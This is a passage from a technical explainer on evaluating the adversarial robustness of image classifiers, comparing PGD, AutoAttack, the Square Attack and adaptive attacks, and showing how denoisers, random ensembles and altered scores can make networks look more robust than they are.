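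The first row uses the settings that most papers copied from one another. On the clean logit pairing network, its result differs from that of the strongest PGD attack by 58 points. Taking more and larger steps accounts for 33 of those points, and restarts account for the other 25.

Restarts mattered because the loss around each image had many local peaks. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30, which is $-\ln 0.1$, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have more than 10%. On some images, only runs from lucky starting points reached that loss. If PGD succeeds from one starting point in 1,000, a single run fails 99.9% of the time, 50 restarts all fail 95% of the time, and 10,000 restarts all fail about once in 22,000.

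The Square Attack got nearly the same result with one run of at most 20,000 queries. The 10,000 restarts could use up to 2 million gradients per image, or 4 million passes through the network, 200 times as many as the Square Attack. On the first network, the Square Attack beat the default PGD run by 56 points but fell two points short of PGD with 10,000 restarts. On the logit squeezing network, the single Square run did better than all the restarts.

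The choice of black-box attack mattered just as much. SignHunter left the clean logit pairing network with 62.1% accuracy, and the default PGD run left it with 62.4%. A tester who used SignHunter to check PGD would have found nearly the same accuracy, but both figures were about 58 points too high.

The ranking of the attacks changes on CIFAR-10, where the tests used a radius of 16/255. The default PGD run left the logit squeezing network with 27.0% accuracy, the Square Attack left it with 7.2%, and PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps left it with 1.7%.

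### What the label "masked gradients" leaves out

On the clean logit pairing network, gradient attacks found adversarial examples from some starting points but not others, so whether the gradients count as masked depends on how many starting points the tester tries. After one default run, the gradients looked masked on most of the test images, but after 10,000 restarts the attack had caused errors on all but 4% of them. Mosbach and colleagues call this a case of masked gradients, even though a gradient attack broke the network.

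So a tester can't tell from the label what to do next. If the loss is exactly flat around the image, another run with the same gradients will probably fail as well, and the tester needs a different source of information. If the loss is merely rugged, more computing time is enough. The label is also a poor guide to how robust the network is. Restarts lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy too, from 92.7% to 88.0%, so on nearly 5% of images the gradient attack failed from most starting points, but the network still classified 88% of images correctly.

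Gradient masking can also defeat one gradient attack but not another. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) trained a large CIFAR-10 network on a two-step attack at a fixed radius. The network's best checkpoint kept 54.76% accuracy under 100 steps of GAMA, the gradient attack that smooths out small bumps in the loss. Its last checkpoint kept 44.87%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Late in training, the network had become resistant to two gradient steps without becoming robust, and GAMA detected this without a black-box attack. Raising the radius gradually during training prevented the drop.

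### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the choices that had gone wrong in evaluations like these. They blamed two parts of ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

Their replacement, APGD, needs only a number of steps. It begins with a step of twice the radius, which takes any pixel value from one edge of its range to the other. Each move is three quarters the new gradient step and one quarter a repeat of the previous move. The attack then stops at set points to decide whether to halve the step size. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if

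- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point so far and continues from there. At a radius of eight pixel levels, the step starts at 16 levels and can shrink to a sixteenth of a level. The long first stretch lets the attack search the whole threat set, and the short later ones refine what it has found.

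Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the networks. The average gain was modest, with accuracy falling from 54.84% under the best single version of PGD to 54.00% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%, a drop more than six times as large as the one from changing the step size.

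### How a confident network switches off cross-entropy

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the network computes from it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, $1-p_y$, all the other probabilities and the whole gradient are close to zero. In exact arithmetic this would not affect L-infinity PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which has about seven significant digits and no positive values below about $10^{-45}$.

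Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the network's logits by the same positive constant doesn't change its prediction on any image. The last column shows a different loss, explained below.

| Multiplier | Logits | $1-p_y$ | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.33 | -0.5 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | -0.5 |
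| 20 | 40, 20, 0 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | -0.5 |
| 200 | 400, 200, 0 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | -0.5 |

At a multiplier of 20, the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The term for the correct class disappears from the gradient, and PGD follows only the gradients of the wrong classes. At 200, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero for every pixel, so PGD stays where it started. Restarts don't help if the network is this confident throughout the threat set.

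Croce and Hein found this on a real CIFAR-10 network, trained by a method that controls the level sets of its output. Almost every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which again changes no prediction, made the same attack far more effective.

They replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

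$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{m}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, and $m$ is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong one. Older attacks used the margin as a loss. It doesn't vanish when the network is confident, but it scales with the logits, so an extreme scale could still cause trouble. Dividing by $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$ cancels the scale, and in the example the loss is -1/2 at every multiplier. The loss lies between -1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. When Croce and Hein compared the losses network by network, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

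### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs its parts in sequence, each on the images that have survived the earlier ones:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps. Each run pushes towards one wrong class, starting with the class that scores highest on the clean image.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, also in nine targeted runs of 100 steps. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat.
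4. The Square Attack, in one run of up to 5,000 queries.

Attacking nine target classes follows the same reasoning as the MultiTargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs with the DLR loss reduced accuracy more than five untargeted restarts did on 35 of 36 networks. The targeted runs lowered accuracy by a further 1.8 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and by a further 12.5 points on a network trained with sensible adversarial training.

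### Square against the gradient attacks

Croce and Hein list the accuracy under each attack separately, and the next table uses their figures to compare the Square Attack with the gradient attacks on some adversarially trained networks under L-infinity changes. The last column counts the images that the network still classifies correctly under the best single gradient attack but not under all four attacks combined. At most that many images were broken only by the Square Attack, since the other two gradient attacks may have broken some of them.

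| Data and training | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | Points behind | Images only Square broke, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 44.28% | 53.10% | 8.8 | 24 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.10% | 59.43% | 6.3 | 2 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 59.54% | 66.63% | 7.1 | 1 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, one step with random start | 43.22% | 53.32% | 10.1 | 1 of 10,000 |
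| CIFAR-100, pre-training on other data | 28.48% | 34.26% | 5.8 | 6 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD with early stopping | 18.98% | 23.57% | 4.6 | 3 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 27.7% | 46.8% | 19.1 | 1 of 1,000 |

On these networks the Square Attack trails by 5 to 19 points and adds almost nothing to the gradient attacks, whereas on MNIST it was the strongest single attack on eight of nine networks. The gap is widest on ImageNet, probably because 5,000 queries are few for an image with some 150,000 pixel values. The Square Attack adds even less when changes to the image are measured in L2. On five CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network trained for L2 robustness, the targeted APGD attack alone lowered accuracy exactly as far as all four attacks together.

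The pattern holds for most of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at the usual L-infinity radius. On 18 of them, the Square Attack left accuracy 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best gradient attack did. On nine others the gap was larger, up to 71 points. On the remaining network, the Square Attack left lower accuracy than the best gradient attack.

The Square Attack doing worse than a gradient attack is weak evidence about a network, since longer searches would narrow some of these gaps. The gap is much larger on randomized networks. On an adversarially trained ensemble that adds noise inside the network, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 48.81% accuracy when it averaged 20 gradients at each step. The Square Attack also averaged over 20 passes but left 78.61%, less than four points below the clean accuracy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient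 Attacks* (2024) points out that AutoAttack's version for randomized networks contains only gradient attacks, which can be ineffective when gradients are masked.

### Seven black-box wins, six of them over a bad loss

The Square Attack does much better when the only gradient attack in the comparison is APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is closest to what most papers had run. It beats APGD on seven of the 28 networks.

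| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Best other gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a different loss, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Control of level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.73% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 32.34% |
| Trained with a different loss, adversarial training | 80.89% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.50% |
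| Feature Scatter | 89.98% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.25% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.10% |

The Square Attack finds many errors that cross-entropy APGD misses. But in six of the seven rows, another gradient attack with the same access as APGD finds more errors than the Square Attack. In the first row, the most extreme case, the Square Attack beats cross-entropy APGD by 54 points, yet another gradient attack breaks the network on every test image.

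This also settles some of the label-only results from the same period, in which RayS had beaten poorly run gradient attacks. RayS had beaten PGD on Feature Scatter, Adversarial Interpolation and sensible adversarial training, leaving between 42% and 47% accuracy. AutoAttack's best gradient attack left 37.29%, 37.54% and 35.41%. The gaps of 7 to 9 points are too large to be explained by the different test set sizes.

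The exception is k-Winners-Take-All, whose loss jumps between small plateaus because each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. FAB broke no images on this network. The Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by 12 points, and a longer run found still more adversarial examples. Croce and Hein used ten restarts of 10,000 queries and reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with the 52.4% reported by the network's designers.

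Any single attack can fail badly. In Croce and Hein's tests, the largest gap between each AutoAttack component and the best component on the same network was 89 points for cross-entropy APGD, 70 for the Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for targeted APGD. The 12-point gap occurred on k-Winners-Take-All, and that case is the main reason to keep a gradient-free attack in the set. On a typical adversarially trained network, the gradient-free attack breaks only a few images that the others miss, but occasionally it reveals that the other three have failed.

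### The leaderboard since

For that reason, Croce and colleagues, who designed RobustBench, added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. When they introduced the warning in 2021, it had flagged one leaderboard entry, the k-Winners-Take-All network. Thirty restarts of the Square Attack then lowered that network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

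The April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity perturbations lists 98 defended networks, along with the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached where that is below AutoAttack's figure. For two of the 98, the lowest accuracy came from an attack that didn't use the target's own gradients. One is k-Winners-Take-All, and the other adds a block that solves a differential equation to an existing robust network. Adversarial images transferred from that existing network lowered the new network's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. On eleven others, extra targeted gradient runs broke between 1 and 13 more images than AutoAttack.

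RobustBench's entry rules bias this count. The leaderboard doesn't accept networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, or networks that run an optimization loop to classify an image. A gradient-free attack would add the most against these designs. The count therefore applies to ordinary adversarially trained networks and is much weaker evidence about defences in general.

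### Better gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to match the strength of targeted attacks with less computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented by Al-Najjar and Jelasity in April 2026, takes APGD's first gradient from the cross-entropy loss and every later one from DLR. Using DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards was consistently weaker. A stronger version, A+, also begins with a few steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. The paper also cites MOS-Attack, a 2025 method that maximizes several losses at once.

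The table gives their results on three networks that were trained with synthetic images and are also listed on RobustBench. The last column gives RobustBench's figure for full AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, smaller network | CIFAR-10, larger network | CIFAR-100, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 73.48% | 48.12% |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 71.61% | 43.92% |
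| A+ | 67.44% | 70.74% | 42.88% |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 70.73% | 42.70% |
| A+ and targeted APGD together | 67.25% | 70.65% | 42.67% |
| Full AutoAttack | 67.31% | 70.69% | 42.67% |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, A+ took 275 seconds and targeted APGD took 1,938, and their results differed by 15 images. Cross-entropy alone still overestimates robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three networks, even though none of them is designed to mask its gradients.

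The last two rows matter most for gradient-free attacks. Two gradient attacks together matched AutoAttack on one network and beat it by four and six images on the other two. These differences probably come from the random starting points, so any contribution from the Square Attack on these networks is smaller than the effect of rerunning the gradient attacks with a different seed. On the CIFAR-100 network, RobustBench credits the lowest known accuracy to MALT, a targeted attack from 2024. That accuracy, 42.66%, is one image below AutoAttack's.

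Addepalli and colleagues tested four CIFAR-100 networks with AutoAttack and with GAMA, a single well-designed gradient attack. GAMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on each network.

### What to check after a black-box win

If a paper reports that a black-box attack reduced a network's accuracy to 45% while PGD reduced it only to 60%, there are five things to try before concluding that the network's gradients are useless. The first three only require changing a setting, and the last requires studying the network.

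1. Add restarts. Run PGD 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times and watch the accuracy. If it keeps falling, the gradients work from some starting points and the attack simply needed more of them, as on the clean logit pairing network. If it levels off well above the black-box result, something affects nearly every start.
2. Change the loss. Try the margin and DLR, with a separate run for each wrong class. Dividing the logits by 10 or 100 is a quick test, since PGD's result should not depend on the scale of the logits. A better loss reversed six of the seven wins on CIFAR-10.
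3. Change the step size. Try a tenth of the radius, a quarter of it and twice the radius, or use APGD. Twice the radius is a poor choice for most networks, so if it clearly wins, the gradients probably carry only rough information.
4. Smooth or estimate the gradient. Average it over slightly noisy copies of the image, or estimate it from scores with SPSA at several probing distances. If this beats the exact gradient, the loss has ripples or jumps that are smaller than the probing distance. A failure here proves little. SPSA left 44.8% on the clean logit pairing network, where a single well-tuned PGD run left 29.1%.
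5. Build an adaptive attack. Find the part of the network that stops the gradient and replace it, when computing derivatives, with something smoother, or attack a similar network without that part and transfer the images.

The black-box attack should be run with as much effort as the gradient attack. On k-Winners-Take-All, restarting the Square Attack lowered accuracy by a further 11 points after it had beaten the gradient attacks. Any images that only the black-box attack breaks after both have been run well still count as broken.

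The last check can matter even when no black-box attack has beaten the gradient attacks. MeanSparse is an operator that removes small variations around the mean from the features of an already trained network. Adding it to the strongest CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and the Square Attack did not trigger the warning. APGD with an approximate gradient for the operator then reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, lower than that of the same network without MeanSparse.

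## 2024 to 2025: networks that hide from gradient attacks and from random search

A black-box attack that beats gradient attacks calls for more tests. Far more often, a black-box attack such as the Square Attack lowers a network's accuracy little or no further than gradient attacks do, and the tester concludes that the gradients were sound. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa built networks for which a tester who drew this conclusion would have overestimated accuracy under attack by more than 70 points.

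### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

They put a small denoising network, DnCNN, in front of an already trained classifier. DnCNN takes in an image and returns an image. It consists of convolutions and other standard layers, plus a skip connection that carries the input straight to the output. They trained it as follows:

1. Freeze all the classifier's weights.
2. Train the denoiser on Mądry and colleagues' objective, using PGD to attack the two networks together.
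3. Use a learning rate of about one in a million, and stop after at most one pass through the training images. Normal adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens of passes at much higher rates.

After so little training, the denoiser returns almost exactly the image it receives, so accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

The table shows accuracy at the usual L-infinity radii for four networks with a denoiser. The underlying classifiers had no adversarial training, and PGD alone reduces each of them to 0% accuracy. The tests used 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, so many of these figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

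| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 97% | 70% | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 96% | 68% | 79% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 85% | 28% | 48% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 2% | 21% |
| PGD with finite differences | 5% | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| PGD that skips the denoiser's gradient | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

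The finite-difference attack changes every pixel in a block by the same amount, measures how the loss changes, and uses the result as the gradient for the whole block. The last attack runs each image through both networks but computes the gradient as if the denoiser were absent, which is a good approximation because the denoiser's output is nearly the same as its input. With ten steps and five restarts, this attack left at most 3% accuracy on any single network tested.

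Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients through 50 steps of PGD and found that they were not vanishing. None were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were close to zero, about as many as without the denoiser. The most extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger with the denoiser, which narrow ripples in its output would explain. If the denoiser shifts a pixel value by at most 0.001, but the shift rises and falls once for every 0.002 change in the input, its slope can reach $2\pi\times0.001/0.002$, or about 3. The skip connection contributes a slope of only 1, so the ripples can reverse the sign of the gradient without visibly changing the image.

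Many researchers had treated PGD training as protection against masked gradients because the known failures on photographs came from one-step training. This recipe trains on multi-step PGD examples and every layer is differentiable, yet it masked the gradients on three datasets with every classifier tried. The cause is probably the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. A denoiser that barely changes the image can't make a frozen classifier robust, but small ripples in the loss surface are enough to make PGD fail, which lowers the training loss.

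Running the Square Attack on one of these networks would have revealed the problem. Increasing the attack radius also revealed it, because accuracy under gradient attack stayed above zero even when the attacker could replace the whole image. By contrast, on three plain PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD with exact gradients beat the finite-difference version by 9 to 13 points.

### Three networks chosen at random

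Boytsov and colleagues then made three such networks and had the defence pick one at random for every query. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results for random ensembles with and without denoisers.

| Ensemble of three | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with finite differences | PGD that skips the denoiser's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no denoisers | 2% | 76% | 66% | |
| ResNet-18 with denoisers | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |
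| Vision transformer, no denoisers | 1% | 78% | 64% | |
| Vision transformer with denoisers | 96% | 81% | 65% | 1% |

The networks in the first and third rows have no defence except the random choice, and ordinary PGD makes them misclassify nearly every image. The Square Attack leaves accuracy at 76% or more on three networks, compared with 1% on a single network.

For example, suppose the three networks' margins on the current image are 1, 2 and 3, and a new square would lower each by 0.1. One randomly drawn network scores the old image, and a second independent draw picks the network that scores the new one. The margin appears to fall in six of the nine equally likely pairs of draws and to rise in the other three. If the square instead raised each margin by 0.1, the margin would still appear to fall in three pairs. On a single fixed network, the attack would always accept the square that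 lowers the margin and reject the one that raises it.

The Square Attack also stores the lowest margin so far, which makes this worse. Once the first network has returned a margin of 1, no result from the other two can be lower until their margins have fallen a long way. The attack is then effectively attacking the first network alone, at a third of the speed, and an image that fools that network may not fool the others.

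The same randomness makes finite-difference estimates unreliable. If two probes 0.02 apart reach different networks whose margins differ by 1, that difference adds 50 to the measured slope. PGD avoids this because each backward pass runs through a single network, so the gradient is correct for whichever network was drawn. The three networks share an architecture and have similar weaknesses, so a step against one usually works against the others.

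The attacker can average repeated queries, but this takes many of them. In the example, the difference between the average of $k$ answers for the old image and the average of $k$ answers for the new one has a random error of about $0.82\sqrt{2/k}$. Shrinking that error to 0.1, the size of the improvement, takes about 133 queries per image, so a budget of 5,000 queries would allow 37 proposals.

The ensembles of ordinary ImageNet classifiers gave almost the same results as single ones. The Square Attack left 2% accuracy on both a single ResNet-18 and an ensemble of three. Perhaps the three were copies of the same pre-trained weights, so the random choice among them made no difference. With denoisers in front, the attack left 48% accuracy.

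### 90.8% and 18.2%

The most misleading results came from CIFAR-10 classifiers that were adversarially trained before the denoiser was added. The adaptive attack ran APGD on these classifiers without the denoiser, then tested the resulting images on the complete defence. All attacks used a radius of 8/255. Starting from the accuracy left after the gradient attacks, the last column divides the drop caused by the Square Attack by the drop caused by the adaptive attack.

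| Radius in the classifier's training | Networks | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks and Square | Adaptive attack | Share of missed errors that Square found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | one | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 67% |
| 4/255 | one | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 59% |
| 8/255 | one | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 56% |
| 2/255 | random choice of three | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% | 2% |
| 4/255 | random choice of three | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% | 3% |
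| 8/255 | random choice of three | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% | 5% |

The best accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench at the time was 71.1%, so the ensemble with 90.8% would have led by almost 20 points if the leaderboard accepted random networks. Someone who runs AutoAttack on a random network outside the leaderboard gets only a warning that is easy to overlook. A network can also be random by accident, for example if a tester forgets to switch off dropout, which disables random units during training.

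Random choice on its own did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures, adversarially trained and without denoisers. These ensembles kept 64% to 67% accuracy under PGD, but only 29% to 47% under AutoAttack's version for random networks, which averages gradients over several draws, combined with the Square Attack. This was slightly lower than the average accuracy of the member networks under PGD. Averaging helps when gradients are only noisy, but not when each network's own gradient is misleading.

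### Random answers

Several defences use randomness to stop query attacks. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds a little Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. An attacker learns by comparing the scores of two nearly identical images, and the noise can change those scores as much as the attacker's own change to the image does. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) extends the argument to label-only attacks, which spend most of their queries near the boundary between two classes, where slight noise flips the label.

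*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the class scores by a new random number at each query, which never changes the predicted label. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.05, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.9% when the multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 43.1% when it ranged up to 1,000. In a shorter test with the smaller range, averaging ten answers per image raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%. The same averaging raised it from 56.8% to 82.7% against a defense that adds noise to the input.

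An attacker who knows about the scaling can do better than averaging by running random search on the DLR loss. This loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the search would get the same answers as on the undefended network. The attack also works with probabilities, since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is proportional to the difference between their scores, although very large multipliers would make some probabilities round to zero.

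Randomness can even help an attacker who is willing to retry. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a random defence with probability $p$ of classifying an image correctly gets $N$ independent attempts all right with probability $p^N$. If the defence picks one of three networks at random for each query, and an image fools only one of them, the defence classifies that image correctly two times in three. If the attacker submits it ten times, the defence is right every time with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%.

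Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random numbers in three published defences. Two were about as robust as before. The third, which removes perturbations with a diffusion model, kept 67% accuracy under APGD, compared with 88% for the random original, but matched the original when it cycled through only three noise patterns. They conclude that most of the robustness came from the deterministic parts. Fixing the random choice is a simple way to test such defences, and Carlini and colleagues recommended it in 2019. It would have shown the weakness of the ensembles with denoisers, since the Square Attack leaves about 1% accuracy on a single CIFAR-10 member without adversarial training.

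### Altered scores

A defence can also mislead query attacks without using randomness. Rounding the scores is the simplest way, and it defeats small probes just as a hard choice of class defeats SPSA. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence is less likely to stop label-only attacks by accident.

Newer defences return scores that mislead the attacker. AAA, an earlier defence of this kind, returns a margin that rises over some intervals where the true margin falls. Dashtbani and colleagues got around this by switching the attack's direction whenever progress stalled, which raised the Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

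Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, designed a replacement that misleads the attacker in both directions. It divides the true margin into intervals, six units long by default. Within each interval, narrow bands alternate between an upper line, where the reported margin falls as the true one falls, and a lower line, where the reported margin rises as the true one falls. For example, the defence reports a true margin of 7.2 in a lower band as 7.44. If the attacker then finds a better image with a true margin of 6.6, the defence reports 7.62 or 8.22, depending on the band, so random search rejects the better image.

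On an ordinary ImageNet network, this defence raised accuracy under the Square Attack from 1.6% to 72.3%, with 2,500 queries per image. Fu and colleagues then tried three modified attacks, the strongest of which sometimes accepts a worse image and reduced accuracy to 60.9%. But that attack is a poor test of the defence, because it left accuracy at a similar 58.1% on the same network without the defence.

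*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more direct defence. It uses the network's own gradients to choose false probabilities, so that the loss an attacker sees slopes in a different direction from the true loss. It leaves the top class unchanged and limits the total change in the probabilities.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the true gradient and the apparent one. A very small step in a random direction helps if it lies on one side of the plane perpendicular to the true gradient, and it seems to help if it lies on the matching side of the plane perpendicular to the apparent gradient. The two disagree for a fraction $\theta/180°$ of directions, so random search makes the wrong decision 28% of the time at 50 degrees and half the time at 90 degrees. Javeri and colleagues' theorem subtracts a correction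 for larger steps, which matters for the Square Attack because its early squares are large.

With 1,000 queries per image on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the defence cut the Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the unmodified Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, while two versions adapted to the defence succeeded on 24.0% (averaging) and 30.1% (switching direction). Because both adaptations did worse than the original attack, these tests are weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against a determined attacker.

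Random scaling and both of the 2026 score-altering defences leave every predicted label unchanged, so any image that fooled the network before still fools it. The network protected by the dashed-line defence therefore has a true robust accuracy of at most 1.6%, not 72.3%. Such defences can still be useful to a company whose attackers can send only a limited number of queries and see only scores. But a failed query attack on such a network is not evidence of robustness in the sense used for PGD-trained networks.

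### Too few queries

A query attack may stop too early even when the model returns unaltered, deterministic scores. Boytsov and colleagues tested an undefended ImageNet vision transformer with no gradient masking. Its accuracy was 0% under PGD, 18% under the Square Attack and 60% under finite differences. The finite-difference attack took only ten steps on a large image, and its gradient estimates were coarse.

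Small query budgets can also make one training recipe look more robust than another. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, report that training with a higher learning rate improves robustness to query attacks by up to 28%, measured with the Square Attack at 500 queries, a tenth of AutoAttack's budget. They argue that a higher learning rate gives a smoother loss, so an attacker needs a larger change to fool the network. Some of the gain may instead come from the attack needing more queries to succeed, and a run with 5,000 or 50,000 queries would help distinguish the two explanations.

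### How much a failed attack is worth

PGD-trained networks are deterministic, return their real scores, and contain no extra component trained to spoil an attack. When several different attacks fail on such a network, that should be stronger evidence of robustness than the same failures on a network that lacks these properties.

How much more? Let $h$ be the number of test images on which the gradient attacks missed an adversarial example, and let $r$ be the probability that the Square Attack finds one on such an image. It will find about $rh$ of them, so a tester who sees $k$ new errors should estimate

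$$h \approx k/r .$$

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the Square Attack added at most 24 errors in 10,000 images. The denoiser results suggest values for $r$, the share of the errors missed by gradient attacks that the Square Attack finds. On a single network with an adversarially trained classifier, $r$ was 0.56 to 0.67. At $r=0.56$, the 24 errors would mean that the gradient attacks missed about 43 images, or 0.4 points of accuracy. For the random ensemble, $r$ was about 0.022. At that value, the same 24 errors would mean about 1,100 missed images, or 11 points.

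So the reply is largely right, but the calculation depends on which errors were used to measure $r$. The 56% was measured on errors hidden by a denoiser, which random search is good at finding. Errors in small, isolated regions of the threat set would be harder for both kinds of attack to find. If $r$ were 0.1, the 24 errors would imply 240 missed images, or 2.4 points.

Running several attacks helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent attacks that each miss 44% of the hidden errors together miss only $0.44^3$, or 9%. If they share the same blind spot, they still miss 44%. On the PGD-trained MNIST network under L2 changes, exact gradients, estimated gradients and transferred images had all missed the same weakness. A failure by SPSA, which follows the local slope as PGD does, is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failure by random search or a label-only attack.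 On the random ensemble, even three independent attacks with $r=0.022$ would together miss 94% of the hidden errors.

### Planting an error to test the attack

A tester doesn't have to guess $r$. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, measure an attack's power by giving it something to find. For each test image, they:

1. Sample some points well inside the threat set and others on its edge.
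2. Keep all the network's layers except the last, and compute their output at each point.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if it can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network, starting from the clean image.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The test also includes random points, to check that the planted errors aren't too easy to hit. It applies to gradient, score-based and label-only attacks.

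They applied it to 13 published defences with evaluations already known to be flawed. To pass, an attack had to find the planted errors on at least 95% of images, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. In one, the attack found them on only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Fixing that and raising PGD from 20 to 75 steps cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic checks, for gradient attacks only, that detect when the optimization has gone wrong.

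Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the attack itself was sound and the flaw was that the testers had given it the wrong labels. How well the planted errors are hidden also depends on the new last layer.

### Designing the attack for the defence

The attack that broke the denoisers used the observation that the denoiser returns nearly the same image it receives, and it needed no new algorithm. AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every network, so it cannot exploit this. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the designers change the defence in response, the attacker has to redesign the attack.

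Designers often test their own defences with adaptive attacks but stop too soon. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke 13 defences published at leading conferences, although their designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

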